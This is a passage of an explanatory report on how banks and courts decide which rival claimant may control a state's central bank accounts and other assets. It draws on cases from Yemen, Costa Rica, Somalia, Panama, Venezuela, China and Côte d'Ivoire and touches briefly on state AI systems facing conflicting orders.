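# Rival governments and the control of central banks, state assets and state AI

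## State, government and the power to give orders about public assets

States own bank balances, gold, buildings, companies and computer systems. A state acts through the people who hold office, who sign its payment orders and open its vaults. In ordinary times, there is little reason to ask whether these people are entitled to act for the state. The question becomes urgent when two people or bodies, known as claimants, each say they are the government of the same state.

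Suppose that a bank in New York holds $100 million for a foreign state. It receives an order to send the money to an account in that state's capital, and later that day a second order cancels the first and directs the money elsewhere. Two different people, each using the title of central bank governor, have signed the orders in the state's name. The bank knows that it owes the money, but it does not know whose signature allows it to pay. Deutsche Bank and the Bank of England took this problem to the English courts after receiving conflicting instructions from two boards of Venezuela's central bank (UK Supreme Court, *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”*, 2021).

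### The owner and its representatives

The state owns public assets. It is a legal person that continues through elections, coups and revolutions, and so do its property and debts. The government is whoever acts for the state at a given moment, much as directors act for a company, which keeps its bank account when shareholders replace the board. Two claimants to government can therefore agree that the state owns the money but dispute who may act for it. Lawyers have criteria for identifying a state's government, although Pavlopoulos (2024), in *The International Legal Criteria for Governmental Status*, accepts that the answer is occasionally uncertain.

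A Russian bank account described in the US Supreme Court's *Guaranty Trust Co. v. United States* (1938) shows how far the distinction between a state and its government can go. The Tsar's government opened the account at Guaranty Trust, a New York bank, in July 1916. Revolution removed that government in March 1917, and in July an official of its successor, the Provisional Government, paid $5 million into the same account. The Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government in November, when the account still held about $5 million. They soon dismissed the ambassador in Washington and the embassy's financial attaché, but the United States continued to treat both men as Russia's representatives. It did not recognise the Soviet government until November 1933.

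Meanwhile, the Soviet authorities had seized ruble deposits that the bank held in Russia. According to the bank's evidence, it set the New York balance against that loss in February 1918 and told the attaché, and later the ambassador, that it owed Russia nothing. In 1933 the Soviet government signed over its claims on Americans to the US government, which sued for the deposit. The bank replied that the six-year limit for suing had run out long before. The US government answered that the six years could not have started while the people actually ruling Russia had no access to American courts.

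The justices rejected that answer. The right to the money had always belonged to the Russian state, "rather than in any particular government which may purport to represent it", and the state had recognised representatives in the United States throughout, so notice to them counted as notice to Russia. The justices declined to ask what "actual" authority the two men had, and sent the case back for the lower court to settle whether the bank had repudiated the debt unconditionally. The ruling meant that the state could lose money because of what its representatives abroad did or failed to do, even when those in power at home had dismissed them years earlier.

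### What a central bank does for a government

Much of a state's money sits in, or passes through, its central bank. A 2009 survey by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, reported that they usually issue banknotes and keep the accounts through which commercial banks settle what they owe one another, and often manage the country's gold and foreign currency. Archer and Bingham add in BIS's *The main tendencies in modern central banking* that almost all central banks also provide banking services to the government, though the range varies.

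A teacher's salary of 500 shows how these functions fit together. The education ministry approves the payment, and the treasury sends an order to the central bank. The central bank lowers the balance of the treasury's account by 500 and raises the balance of the teacher's commercial bank by the same amount. The commercial bank then adds 500 to the teacher's account. So far, the payment consists only of entries in ledgers. If the teacher wants banknotes, the commercial bank hands them over and gets more from the central bank. If the government wants to buy wheat abroad, it needs foreign currency. To get it, the government usually sends an order to a foreign custodian, an institution that holds reserves for the state and acts on the state's instructions.

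Many governments pool their money in a treasury single account. *Treasury Single Account*, a technical note by Pattanayak and Fainboim (2011) for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), defines it as a bank account, or a set of linked accounts, through which the government makes and receives all its payments. Ministries may keep accounts at commercial banks, but the banks transfer the balances to a main account at the end of each day. Pattanayak and Fainboim say the main account should be at the central bank. They recommend the arrangement because a government with cash scattered across many accounts earns little on it and borrows when it already has the money. If two rival governments claim such an account, the one whose orders the central bank accepts gets nearly all of the state's cash at once, and the other may occupy ministries whose accounts are empty.

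The central bank can also lend to the government, although in the treasury framework in the World Bank's *Cash Management and Monetary Policy* (2026), a government does not borrow directly from its central bank. By the end of 2014, Yemen's government owed its central bank $3.5 billion, roughly a tenth of the country's output that year, according to *Yemen Without a Functioning Central Bank*, a 2016 report by the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute. For a claimant with weak tax revenue, such credit may matter as much as the balance in the account.

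A claimant who cannot pay soldiers, police officers and clerks will have trouble keeping their service. Libya's central bank pays state salaries nationwide and is the only body authorised to manage the oil revenue that makes up more than 90 per cent of government income, as The National's *Can Libya function without a central bank?* (2024) reported. In Yemen, the Sana'a Center counted 1.2 million people on the state payroll, about a quarter of everyone in work. More than 400,000 of them were under the defence ministry.

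In Yemen's civil war, the Houthis, an armed movement, took the capital, Sana'a, in September 2014. President Abdu Rabbu Mansour Hadi, whose government other states continued to recognise, fled the country in March 2015. The central bank stayed in Sana'a, and for more than a year both sides tacitly agreed to leave it alone. It kept paying everyone on the defence ministry's 2014 payroll, including soldiers on both sides of the front. Every few weeks a plane carried banknotes worth several million dollars from Sana'a to Aden, the southern port that Hadi's side held, according to *How Yemen's wartime central bank keeps country afloat* (2016), a Reuters report published in Dawn.

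Neutrality benefited the Houthis more than Hadi's side. The Houthis had added thousands of their own fighters to the army's rolls after taking the capital, while Hadi's side recruited many of its troops later and relied on Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to pay them. The Houthis also held the larger cities, where most civil servants lived, and took a "war tax" out of their salaries.

### Four elements of control

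When people speak of a government's "control" of the central bank, they mean four things together. A working government normally has all four, but a government can have some without the others.

Recognition is a decision by another state or an international body to treat one claimant as the government. Signing authority is the narrower right, registered with a particular bank, to give valid orders about a particular account. Possession is a physical or technical hold on an asset, such as the building, the cash, the codes or the servers. Effective control is broader than possession and means actual command of a country's territory, officials and armed forces. Staff obedience is whether the people who know how to run the payment system follow a claimant's orders, which they can do well, badly or not at all.

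In an invented country, international recognition, signing authority, physical control and the obedience of staff could each belong to a different person. Foreign governments recognise an exiled president-elect. The only signature on file at the state's bank in New York belongs to the central bank governor, who supports neither side and has left for a third country. A general's troops occupy the central bank, including its vault and servers. The payment staff follow a deputy governor, who has told them to stay at home until the politicians agree. The army is now due its month-end payment of 20 million.

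The president-elect can press foreign governments for help, but the New York bank does not yet have her signature. The governor can order that bank to release dollars but cannot get them to the barracks. The general could blow open the vault and hand out whatever notes are inside, but he would have no working payroll system and no access to the money abroad. The deputy governor can restart the system or keep it shut but has no right to decide who gets the money. Each of the four can obstruct the others more easily than act alone, so nobody receives a normal salary payment.

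On 30 July 2016 the prime minister in President Hadi's government in Yemen wrote to the IMF, asking it to freeze the central bank's accounts and stop accepting the signatures of the governor, Mohammed Bin Humam, and his deputy. In August the government asked other foreign institutions to deny the bank access to its reserves, alleging that the bank had passed about $4 billion to the Houthis and their allies. The institutions complied. Bin Humam called the allegations baseless and asked for an independent audit. He still had his office, staff and ledgers, but foreign institutions no longer followed his orders about most of the bank's money abroad. The government had also cut the bank off from its banknote printers in Russia, and by August the bank was running out of cash for salaries.

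On 18 September Hadi replaced Bin Humam, who stepped down, and moved the bank's headquarters to Aden. The recognised government had appointed the new governor, but some 800 experienced employees were still in Sana'a, along with payroll and balance-sheet archives kept largely on paper. Recognition did not quickly secure the bank's reserves either, and in 2017 the Washington Institute, a US think tank, noted that continuing questions about the relocated bank's authority were hindering its access to them. In January 2017 Hadi's government accused the Houthis of refusing to hand over the lists of employees, according to *Unpaid state salaries deepen economic pain in Yemen*, a Reuters report carried by Gulf Times. By then most state workers had gone unpaid for months. One of them told Middle East Eye that he did not know which of the two central banks was responsible for his pay.

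The Sana'a Center blamed the decision to move the bank and thought the claims against Bin Humam groundless. One author had worked at the central bank since 2003, which is a reason for some caution, but the IMF's mission chief for Yemen had also described the bank as serious about neutrality. The institute judged in 2016 that the Houthis could not plausibly set up their own central bank because it would lack the legitimacy to open accounts abroad or print money. That judgment underestimated what a group can do inside a country when it holds the existing bank and its staff. By mid-2024 the two sides were running rival central banks and using different banknotes at different exchange rates, according to *Fight for control of Yemen's banks between rebels, government*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

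### The risk of paying twice

A bank deposit is a debt that the bank owes to the depositor. If the bank pays someone who had no right to order the payment, it may still owe the depositor the full sum.

Suppose the bank holding the $100 million in New York obeys claimant A and sends the money, but a court decides two years later that only claimant B could give orders for the state. The bank would then have to pay another $100 million on B's instructions, so it would have spent $200 million to settle a debt of $100 million. It could try to recover the first payment from A, but A may have spent it on soldiers' wages. A custodian of gold may likewise have to replace bars that it released to the wrong person.

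Even a small doubt can cost the bank far more than it earns from the account. If the bank is 95 per cent sure that A is entitled, and expects to recover nothing after a mistake, its expected loss from obeying A is 5 per cent of the $100 million balance, or $5 million. If it earns $50,000 a year from the account, one year's fee would justify the risk only if the chance of error were below 0.05 per cent. No banker can be that sure about a contested presidency, so the bank has good reason to do nothing or to ask a court to decide. Doing nothing is also risky, because the claimant whose order the bank ignores may sue it for breach of contract.

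Others who handle an asset can also be sued. In 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, the Banco de España sued over silver that the US Treasury had bought. According to *Banco de Espana v. Federal Reserve Bank*, the defendants were the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had acted as the Treasury's agent; a shipping company that had carried some of the silver; and the official in charge of the assay office that held it.

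The law of the place where the asset is held can remove this risk. The justices in *Guaranty Trust* reasoned that recognition exists to let Americans know which government they can safely do business with, and that a later change of recognition does not undo business already done. In April 1941 Congress gave banks a more specific protection, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits*. Once the Secretary of State certifies that a named person may dispose of a foreign state's property, a bank that pays on that person's order owes nothing more. In the example, if a bank paid A under such a certificate and B later prevailed, the foreign state would bear the loss, not the bank.

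### State AI systems

State AI systems raise the same question of whose orders count. Such a system might calculate pensions, sort intelligence reports or prepare administrative decisions. It runs on someone's computers, takes instructions from whoever holds its keys, passwords and accounts, and needs people to maintain it. If one claimant orders the operator to stop pension payments to a rebellious province and the other orders it to continue, the operator is in much the same position as the bank with two letters. Foreign governments may recognise one claimant while the other's officials hold the passwords, a third party owns the servers and the engineers refuse to work for either. Only one claimant can spend a given sum of money, but both could run the same AI model if each obtained a copy of its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. A claimant could also need fewer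 people's cooperation if an AI system did the work of many clerks.

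## Recognition: who counts as the government, and how a bank is told

A bank that receives conflicting orders in the name of one state needs an answer about who governs there that will protect the bank even if it later turns out to be wrong. The bank usually looks to the host state, the state whose law binds it, for that answer. Officials and judges in host states have used two tests: who actually runs the country, and who took office under the country's own rules. In most countries the same people pass both tests, but they may not after a coup or when a president loses an election and refuses to leave.

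### Effective control

Under the test of effective control, a claimant is the government if it actually commands the country, most people obey it, and it looks likely to last. How it came to power does not matter.

William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, applied this test in 1923 as sole arbitrator between Great Britain and Costa Rica in the Tinoco arbitration. The United Nations' reports list the award as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)*. In January 1917 Costa Rica's secretary of war, Frederico Tinoco, used the armed forces to overthrow President Alfredo González, on the ground that González was seeking a re-election that the constitution forbade. Tinoco then called an election, stood in it and won by some 61,000 votes to 259. A new constitution followed in June. Tinoco governed for two years without armed resistance, then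 resigned in August 1919 and left for Europe.

The restored government cancelled Tinoco's contracts and some of the banknotes he had issued. Britain complained on behalf of two companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998 notes of 1,000 colones each, which it had received in payment of a cheque from Tinoco's administration, and an oil company held a concession from the same administration.

Taft began with the principle that a state continues through changes of government. The legal writers he quoted concluded that a government in full command of a country can borrow and sign contracts for it, since foreigners have nobody else to deal with. Costa Rica replied that Tinoco had broken the constitution of 1871. Taft answered that every revolution breaks the old constitution. If only a government that respected it could bind the state, no revolution could produce a government, yet many have. He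 therefore asked whether everyone within reach of Tinoco's government had accepted its control, and whether any rival was governing in its place. He found that it had been "an actual sovereign government".

Costa Rica also pointed out that the United States, Britain, France and Italy had refused to recognise Tinoco. Twenty other states, including Bolivia and the Vatican, had recognised him. Taft treated recognition as evidence of control. He thought a refusal was weak evidence that Tinoco lacked control when the refusing state had considered how Tinoco came to power rather than whether he ruled. Britain's own refusal did not stop it from bringing the claims, because Costa Rica had not relied on that refusal to its detriment.

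Both companies still lost. Probe International's copy of the *Annual Digest of Public International Law Cases* (1988) records that Taft found the banking transactions "full of irregularities". A ruler in effective control could bind the state for the purposes of government, but the bank had known that Tinoco would live on the money abroad. The oil concession failed because it did not comply even with Tinoco's own constitution.

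The argument is weakest when the asset is money held abroad, because money helps create the control that the test is meant to measure. A general who has held the capital for a week may be unable to hold it for a year without paying his soldiers, so a foreign bank that pays him because he is in control may help keep him there. The requirement that a government be well established partly answers this objection. However, Taft was judging two years of rule after they had ended, while a bank may have to decide whether to follow an order on the day it arrives.

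### Lawful origin

Under the test of lawful origin, a claimant is the government if it holds office under the country's constitution, usually because it won an election, even if someone else controls the capital.

Its supporters treat a government as the agent of the people who live under it. The constitution sets out how the people choose who may spend public money, and they have not chosen a man who seizes the presidential palace. On this view, a bank that obeys him pays someone with no more right to the money than a burglar with a company's stolen cheque book. It also helps him stay in power and gives other officers a reason to attempt a coup.

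The United States took this approach to Tinoco. Two weeks after the coup it announced that it would not recognise any government in Costa Rica unless it was clearly "elected by legal and constitutional means". It also warned Americans that it would not support claims arising from business with those who had overthrown González. The five Central American republics had similarly agreed in a 1907 treaty not to recognise a government that came from a coup or revolution until freely elected representatives had reorganised the country in constitutional form.

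A century later, foreign governments went further and recognised an election winner who had no control of the country. In December 2016 Adama Barrow won the presidential election in the Gambia, in West Africa. The incumbent, Yahya Jammeh, first conceded and then rejected the result, and he kept control of the capital and the army. Barrow took the oath on 19 January 2017 in the Gambian embassy in neighbouring Senegal. The same day, the UN Security Council endorsed African regional bodies' recognition of him as president. Jammeh left two days later, with West African troops already in the country. Recognising Barrow before he had control was in effect a bet that he would gain it, and the troops helped him do so.

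The main difficulty is that an outsider has to interpret another country's constitution, often when each side accuses the other of breaking it. González's opponents accused him of planning an unlawful re-election before Tinoco did anything unlawful. A ruler who took power by force can also hold an election afterwards and claim to have won it. Taft noted that every party to the 1907 treaty except Nicaragua regarded Tinoco's election and new constitution as meeting its terms. But Tinoco commanded the army and won by 61,000 votes to 259, which is poor evidence that voters had a choice.

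A lawful claimant without control also cannot do much of what a government does with money, such as paying teachers. But the case for favoring whoever has effective control is weaker for assets held abroad than for business already done inside the country. A merchant in Costa Rica in 1918 could deal with Tinoco or with no government at all, so there was good reason to let Tinoco's ordinary contracts stand. A bank in New York, however, can hold a deposit until the dispute is settled.

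### Who applies the tests

In the United States the President decides which government to recognize, and no statute obliges the President to use either test. The leading decision is the US Supreme Court's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem in 2002 to American parents, who asked the embassy to record his place of birth as Israel in his passport. An act of Congress gave them the right to this, but the State Department refused because American presidents had never acknowledged any country's sovereignty over the city.

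The majority held that the power to recognise foreign states and governments belongs to the President alone, and that Congress could not make the President contradict a decision on recognition. The justices relied partly on the Constitution, under which the President receives ambassadors, and partly on the country's need to speak "with one voice" about which governments are legitimate. Congress kept its power over many of the policies that come before and after recognition. A change of presidential policy can thus move the authority over a state's assets without any change in that state's constitution. In March 2026 the US government told a court in New York that it recognised Delcy Rodríguez as Venezuela's sole head of state, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?*

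Britain tried to stop recognising governments because people kept mistaking recognition for approval. The foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, told Parliament on 28 April 1980 that Britain would in future recognise only states, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates. Ministers would decide how to deal with a regime that took power unconstitutionally by judging whether it controlled the territory and seemed likely to keep control. When another peer asked how a court would find out the government's view of a regime, Carrington replied that it would be "left to be inferred" from the government's dealings with that regime (Hansard, 23 May 1980). A minister confirmed in January 1998 that the policy still stood (Hansard, 1998).

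This left English judges to work out for themselves who governed a country. The Queen's Bench Division had to do so in March 1992 in *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) S.A.*, a case about a cargo of rice. The Somali state had bought the rice in January 1991 for delivery at Mogadishu. President Siad Barre's government fell that month, and fighting prevented the ship from unloading. The court took charge of the matter at the shipowners' request, and the sale of the cargo brought in about $2.35 million.

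Solicitors for an interim government asked for $2 million of this money, saying Somalia urgently needed it for famine relief. A conference in Djibouti in July 1991, attended by foreign governments and six Somali groups, had named the interim president. His prime minister was working from a hotel in Riyadh. Somalia's ambassador to the United Nations, whom Barre had appointed, opposed the payment and said the country had no government.

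Mr Justice Hobhouse set out what a court should consider:

- whether the claimant is the constitutional government of the state;
- how much administrative control it has over the territory, of what kind, and how stable;
- whether the British government deals with it, and on what footing;
- in marginal cases, how widely other states recognise it.

The interim government did not qualify as the government of Somalia. The Djibouti agreement did not make it Barre's constitutional successor, and it governed no territory. British diplomats kept in touch with all the factions but dealt with none as a government. The ambassador could not speak for Somalia either, since the government that appointed her was gone. Hobhouse left the money in court, which kept it safe but meant it could not be used to feed anyone.

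Hobhouse's list takes account of lawful origin as well as effective control. He observed that a constitutional government may keep its status for a time after losing control, whereas insurgents have to win control before they count as a government.

That distinction decided who could sign for a bank account in *Sierra Leone Telecommunications Co. Ltd v. Barclays Bank plc* (1998). The state-owned company had an account in London and had authorised four people to sign payment requests. After a coup in 1997, the new junta appointed its own board, which tried to revoke their authority. According to 7KBW's summary of the case (1998), the company's articles gave the power to appoint directors to "the Government of Sierra Leone", so the bank had to know whether the junta was the government. The judge applied the factors from the Somali case and held that it was not, and that the original signatories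 could still sign, although the elected president was then in exile. Where British ministers do expressly recognise someone, as they did with Juan Guaidó of Venezuela in 2019, English judges must follow them.

The United Nations decides only who may sit in a state's seat. Delegates to the General Assembly need credentials from their head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A committee of nine member states examines these and reports to the Assembly, which makes the final decision. Under a 1950 resolution, members should consider the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and the circumstances of each case when rival governments claim a seat, which allows for both tests. In December 2010, the Assembly accepted the diplomats of Alassane Ouattara, who had won an election in Côte d'Ivoire, while his rival still held the presidential palace. The committee can also postpone a decision.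 After the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, the committee did so that December, and the ousted government's ambassador kept the seat.

A seat at the United Nations does not give a government authority to sign for a bank account. Hobhouse had evidence that UN officials addressed Somalia's interim president by that title, but he noted that even a vote on credentials is not recognition. Such a vote may still influence a bank's lawyers, who will read it as a sign of where other governments stand.

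The IMF relies on its members' views to decide which government to deal with. When Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela asked for an emergency loan of $5 billion in March 2020, the Fund turned it down. It said that it deals with governments recognised by the international community, as reflected in its membership, and that there was "no clarity" on recognition. This practice spares the Fund's staff from judging an election or a coup, but a serious split among the members can keep money from both claimants for years.

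### How section 25B turns recognition into a bank instruction

A president's statement that a certain person leads a foreign country does not tell a bank clerk whose signature to accept. Section 25B of the Federal Reserve Act, the 1941 protection for banks that lawyers also cite as 12 U.S.C. 632, closes that gap. The text that the Federal Reserve publishes sets out a sequence:

1. A bank holds property in the name of a foreign state that the United States recognises, or of that state's central bank.
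2. The state's accredited representative in the United States, normally its ambassador, certifies to the Secretary of State the name of a person with authority to receive, control or dispose of the property.
3. The Secretary of State accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the bank.
4. The bank pays or transfers the property on that person's order. The law then presumes conclusively that the payment was lawful, so that no later evidence can rebut it, and the bank owes nothing more.

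The sequence starts with recognition of the state, which is rarely in doubt. Two rival claimants may each have sent an ambassador, and the Secretary of State chooses between them by deciding which ambassador speaks for the country. If the Secretary does not accept a claimant's ambassador, that claimant cannot begin the procedure, however much of the country it governs.

Parallel paragraphs cover the Federal Reserve banks and "insured" banks, meaning those with federal deposit insurance. Property includes gold, securities and deposits. A foreign bank counts as a central bank if it has authority to perform at least one of a central bank's functions.

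When Congress passed the law, Germany had occupied much of Europe and several governments were in exile in London. According to the House committee's report, American banks faced disputes over who could withdraw foreign deposits and gold. They could pay "at their peril", or refuse until a court decided. A long lawsuit might leave a friendly government without funds during a war.

The text releases a bank from liability if it pays but does not expressly require it to pay, so a claimant with a certificate may still need a court order against a reluctant bank. Sanctions also remain in force, so a claimant recognised by the President could still have to wait for the Treasury. If a transaction needs a government licence, the Secretary of State cannot act until the responsible agency gives notice that it has issued one or will do so on application. The certificate then covers only the property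 named in that notice.

### Panama in 1988

Courts tested the procedure most fully after a failed dismissal in Panama. On 25 February 1988 President Eric Arturo Delvalle dismissed General Manuel Noriega, the commander of the armed forces, but Noriega refused to go. The next day the National Assembly voted Delvalle out of office, and the cabinet put Manuel Solís Palma in charge of the presidency. The United States continued to recognise Delvalle. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Squeeze on Noriega Triggers Bank Crisis* that he was by then in hiding.

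*Republic of Panama v. Republic Nat. Bank of NY* (1988), a decision of the federal district court in New York, shows how quickly Delvalle's side moved. His ambassador in Washington, Juan Sosa, wrote to four New York banks telling them to pay nothing from Panama's accounts without his authority. On 2 March Judge MacMahon temporarily barred Republic National Bank from debiting Panama's account. The same day, John Whitehead, the acting Secretary of State, certified that only Sosa was entitled to control Panamanian state property in American banks, and Republic National agreed to move the money to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A second bank, Irving Trust, agreed to make no payments except under existing letters of credit.

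Marine Midland and Bankers Trust held out. About $50 million was in dispute, and they argued that the judge did not need to intervene before a full trial because, if they paid the wrong person, Panama could sue and they could afford to pay again. MacMahon rejected this because money awarded later could not repair the damage. He wrote that whichever side obtained the funds would have "a decisive advantage" in the struggle to govern Panama, so Delvalle's government might not survive until the end of a trial.

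MacMahon then went through the conditions of the statute. The banks held property for Panama or its central bank. Sosa was the accredited representative and had named himself as the person with authority. The Secretary of State had accepted and certified this. MacMahon saw nothing further for a judge to decide. He ordered the banks to follow Sosa's instructions and refused to hear Palma's representatives, because the United States did not recognise the government that had sent them.

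Banco Nacional de Panamá, the state-owned bank that had some of the accounts in its name, raised a harder objection. It said that it was not a central bank and that part of the frozen money belonged to private depositors. MacMahon answered that it handled government funds and could issue government bonds abroad, and that one such function was enough to make it a central bank. This broad definition made the law quick to apply, but it also put an ambassador in control of money that ordinary Panamanians may have regarded as theirs.

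Section 25B covered only money in banks, so the US government handled other payments differently. At the end of March it announced that it would pay whatever it owed Panama into an account at the New York Federal Reserve, opened at Delvalle's request, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). It also urged American companies to follow Delvalle's directions about what they owed. In June, in *Republic of Panama v. Air Panama Internacional* (1988), a federal judge in Florida issued an injunction against the airline after Delvalle's side asked him to stop its payments to Noriega and Palma.

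MacMahon was wrong that the money would be decisive. Recognition and a certificate gave Delvalle's representatives control of the deposits abroad, and the loss hurt Noriega badly because Panama used the dollar as its currency. But Noriega kept the army, the ministries and the territory, and he ruled for another 21 months, until American troops invaded in December 1989.

### Venezuela in January 2019

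The same procedure took only a few days for Venezuela. On 23 January 2019 President Trump recognised Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, as interim president and called Nicolás Maduro's government illegitimate. Two days later the State Department accepted Guaidó's envoy, Carlos Vecchio, as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who heads an embassy when there is no ambassador. The dates come from a brief that Guaidó's lawyers filed in a Delaware case in the name of the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela (2020).

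Vecchio's acceptance supplied the accredited representative that section 25B requires. On the same day, 25 January, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified Guaidó's authority to receive and control certain property in the accounts of Venezuela's government and central bank at the New York Federal Reserve and at insured banks. The State Department made the certificate public on 29 January. The person certified in Panama's case had been the ambassador, but Guaidó was the claimant himself, and he was in Caracas and controlled none of the ministries there.

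Guaidó's claim to the presidency rested on lawful origin, though he had not won a presidential election. The National Assembly regarded Maduro's re-election as illegitimate under the constitution, and Guaidó, as the Assembly's president, claimed the office as vacant. Trump described the Assembly as the only legitimate branch of government that Venezuelans had duly elected. Maduro would have won easily under a test of effective control.

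Maduro's side argued in the Delaware case that Trump had recognised Guaidó without withdrawing recognition from Maduro. Guaidó's lawyers pointed to the word "illegitimate" and to a later White House reference to Maduro's "previous regime". They also relied on older Supreme Court authority that recognition retroactively validates what a government has done since it began. That rule helps a new claimant defend its own appointments, but under *Guaranty Trust* it does not undo a bank's earlier business with the government recognised at the time.

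The United States had authorised Guaidó to give orders about Venezuelan state money, but the people who knew what the state owed still worked for Maduro. In May 2019 a federal judge in New York paused a creditor's lawsuit against the state oil company because, according to Guaidó's brief, his administration lacked full access to the staff and documents of the government and its companies.

### Bank of China v. Wells Fargo

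A judge who has a certificate does not have to decide how much recognition should count. Judge Goodman, of the federal court in San Francisco, decided that question without relying on section 25B in *Bank of China v. Wells Fargo Bank & Union Trust Co* (1952). The Chinese state owned two-thirds of the shares in the Bank of China, which had about $800,000 on deposit at Wells Fargo. By October 1949 Communist forces controlled the Chinese mainland, and the Nationalist government was retreating to Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Each government had its own Bank of China, with its own directors, and each claimed the deposit.

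The struggle had reached Wells Fargo by cable, as the Ninth Circuit's *Bank of China v. Wells Fargo Bank & Union Trust Co* (1953) recounts. Banks used secret test keys to check that a cable was genuine. In April 1949 the Bank of China's foreign department moved to Hong Kong and sent new keys to the banks it dealt with. On 27 June a cable arrived from Shanghai with the old key. It announced that the Communist army's administration had taken over the bank, that the officers in Hong Kong had lost their posts, and that Wells Fargo should treat their signatures and test key as void. In response, a Wells Fargo vice-president put the account in the Hong Kong office's name. But when that office asked for $600,000 in October, Wells Fargo's lawyers told the vice-president not to pay without a court judgment.

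Goodman at first declined to choose. In July 1950 he allowed Wells Fargo to pay the deposit into court and postponed the case, because he doubted that the Nationalists could hold Formosa and he could not tell how the mainland bank would use the money. In 1952 both governments were still in power. The Communist government, which the United States did not recognise, ruled more than 460 million people, and the Nationalist government about 6 million. Both banks were doing business at home and through branches abroad.

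The Nationalists' lawyers emphasised that theirs was the only Chinese government the United States recognised. Goodman treated this as one fact to weigh with the others, not as decisive. Presidents had come to use recognition as a bargaining tool in diplomacy, so granting or withholding it did not necessarily express a view about every act of a government or every asset. If only one government had been able to act for China in the matter, a court might have accepted that government even if the President refused to deal with it.

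But two governments were able to act. Goodman considered dividing the deposit according to how much of the bank's work each side was doing, or awarding it all to the bank that most resembled the original company. Either would have required him to judge which government better served China, and he did not think an American court should do that. So he followed the President's position and awarded the deposit to the Nationalist bank. There was little doubt about that position, since American soldiers were then fighting Communist Chinese forces in Korea.

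Recognition therefore decided the outcome, but only after Goodman had examined who governed what. In the Panama case MacMahon cited this decision for a simpler rule, that official recognition of one of two claimants is conclusive. He answered Goodman's reservations in a footnote, saying that the American position on Delvalle was completely unambiguous. *Zivotofsky* strengthened the President's position, but it concerned a dispute between the President and Congress, not a case like the one Goodman imagined, in which the recognised claimant has no means of using an asset for its intended purposes.

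Wells Fargo avoided paying the deposit twice, but it had to pay interest. Nobody appealed against the award of the deposit, but the Nationalist bank appealed for interest, and two of the three appeal judges agreed with it. Wells Fargo had kept the use of the money after refusing to pay. It could have started an interpleader, in which a debtor hands the money to a court and the rival claimants argue over it there. The judges set interest at California's legal rate of 7 per cent, until the day the money went into court. Excluding a short postponement, that comes to about $32,000 on the $600,000 demand alone.

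The third judge dissented in *Bank of China v Wells Fargo Bank and Union Trust Co*, objecting that the bank had no safe course when the demand arrived. Even the trial judge had needed more than two years and fresh evidence to decide who was entitled to the money. California's legislature had meanwhile tried to provide a safe course with a 1951 law. It allowed banks to disregard claims and notices cancelling signatures if they came from territory under an authority that the United States did not recognise as the territory's lawful government. A bank had to take notice only if a court ordered it to, or if the sender provided a bond to cover its losses.

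## Signatures and possession: Côte d'Ivoire's accounts at the regional central bank

The deposits that Delvalle and Noriega both claimed were in New York, where neither man had soldiers. Côte d'Ivoire's government kept its accounts at the Central Bank of West African States (BCEAO), which the country shares with seven others. In December 2010 the ministers who direct the bank gave one claimant to the Ivorian presidency the sole right to sign for the accounts. The other claimant controlled Abidjan, where the bank had its main Ivorian branch. He kept withdrawing money for a month, and he stayed in power for almost eleven weeks after the bank refused to pay him.

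### Two results from one election

On 28 November 2010 Ivorians voted in the second round of a long-delayed presidential election. A civil war in 2002 and 2003 had split the country into a rebel-held north and a government-held south, and many hoped the vote would complete its reunification. Laurent Gbagbo, the incumbent, faced Alassane Ouattara, a former prime minister who had also worked for the IMF and the regional central bank, the BCEAO.

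The electoral commission gave Ouattara 54.1 per cent of the vote and Gbagbo 45.9 per cent. Gbagbo alleged rigging in areas that former rebels controlled. The Constitutional Council, the court that proclaims final results, then threw out more than half a million votes from Ouattara's northern strongholds, according to Fox News' *Gbagbo seizes Ivory Coast electricity company*, an Associated Press (AP) report. That left Gbagbo ahead by 51.45 to 48.55 per cent, and the Council declared him the winner.

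Gbagbo's claim had some basis in Ivorian law, because the Constitutional Council has the final say on election results. But if irregularities were serious enough to affect the outcome, the electoral code required the Council to annul the election, and a new vote was to follow within 45 days. The Council instead cancelled the votes of whole districts and declared Gbagbo the winner on the remaining votes. Its president, Yao N'Dré, was a political ally of Gbagbo.

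The peace agreements that led to the election gave the United Nations the task of certifying it. Choi Young-jin, who headed the UN mission (ONUCI), had the tally sheets checked separately. He concluded that Ouattara would have won even if every complaint from Gbagbo's side about the sheets had been justified. He explained the certification to West African heads of state in Abuja, Nigeria, on 7 December, according to ONUCI's *Sommet extraordinaire de la CEDEAO sur la Côte d'Ivoire* (2010). On 23 December the General Assembly voted unanimously to accept Ouattara's diplomats, according to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline.

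By then each man had formed a government. Ouattara ran his from the Golf Hotel in Abidjan, which 800 UN peacekeepers protected and Gbagbo's soldiers blockaded. Gbagbo had the army, state television and the treasury, customs and tax offices. He would have passed a test of effective control in the south, where most of the state's revenue came from, but Ouattara had the better claim to have won the election.

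### A bank that no member controls

The BCEAO issues the CFA franc, which is pegged to the euro, for Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea-Bissau, Mali, Niger, Senegal and Togo. It also manages the eight countries' pooled foreign reserves and keeps their treasuries' accounts. The members created it by treaty in 1962 as an international institution and own it in equal shares, according to its audited accounts for 2010 (BCEAO 2017). Côte d'Ivoire, by far the largest economy of the eight, therefore owns one-eighth of the bank.

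The eight countries also form the West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU), whose institutions direct the bank. The heads of state choose the governor. Below them, a Council of Ministers supervises the bank and gives it instructions. The governor runs the bank from Dakar, Senegal. A monetary policy committee sets interest rates, and a board of directors approves the budget.

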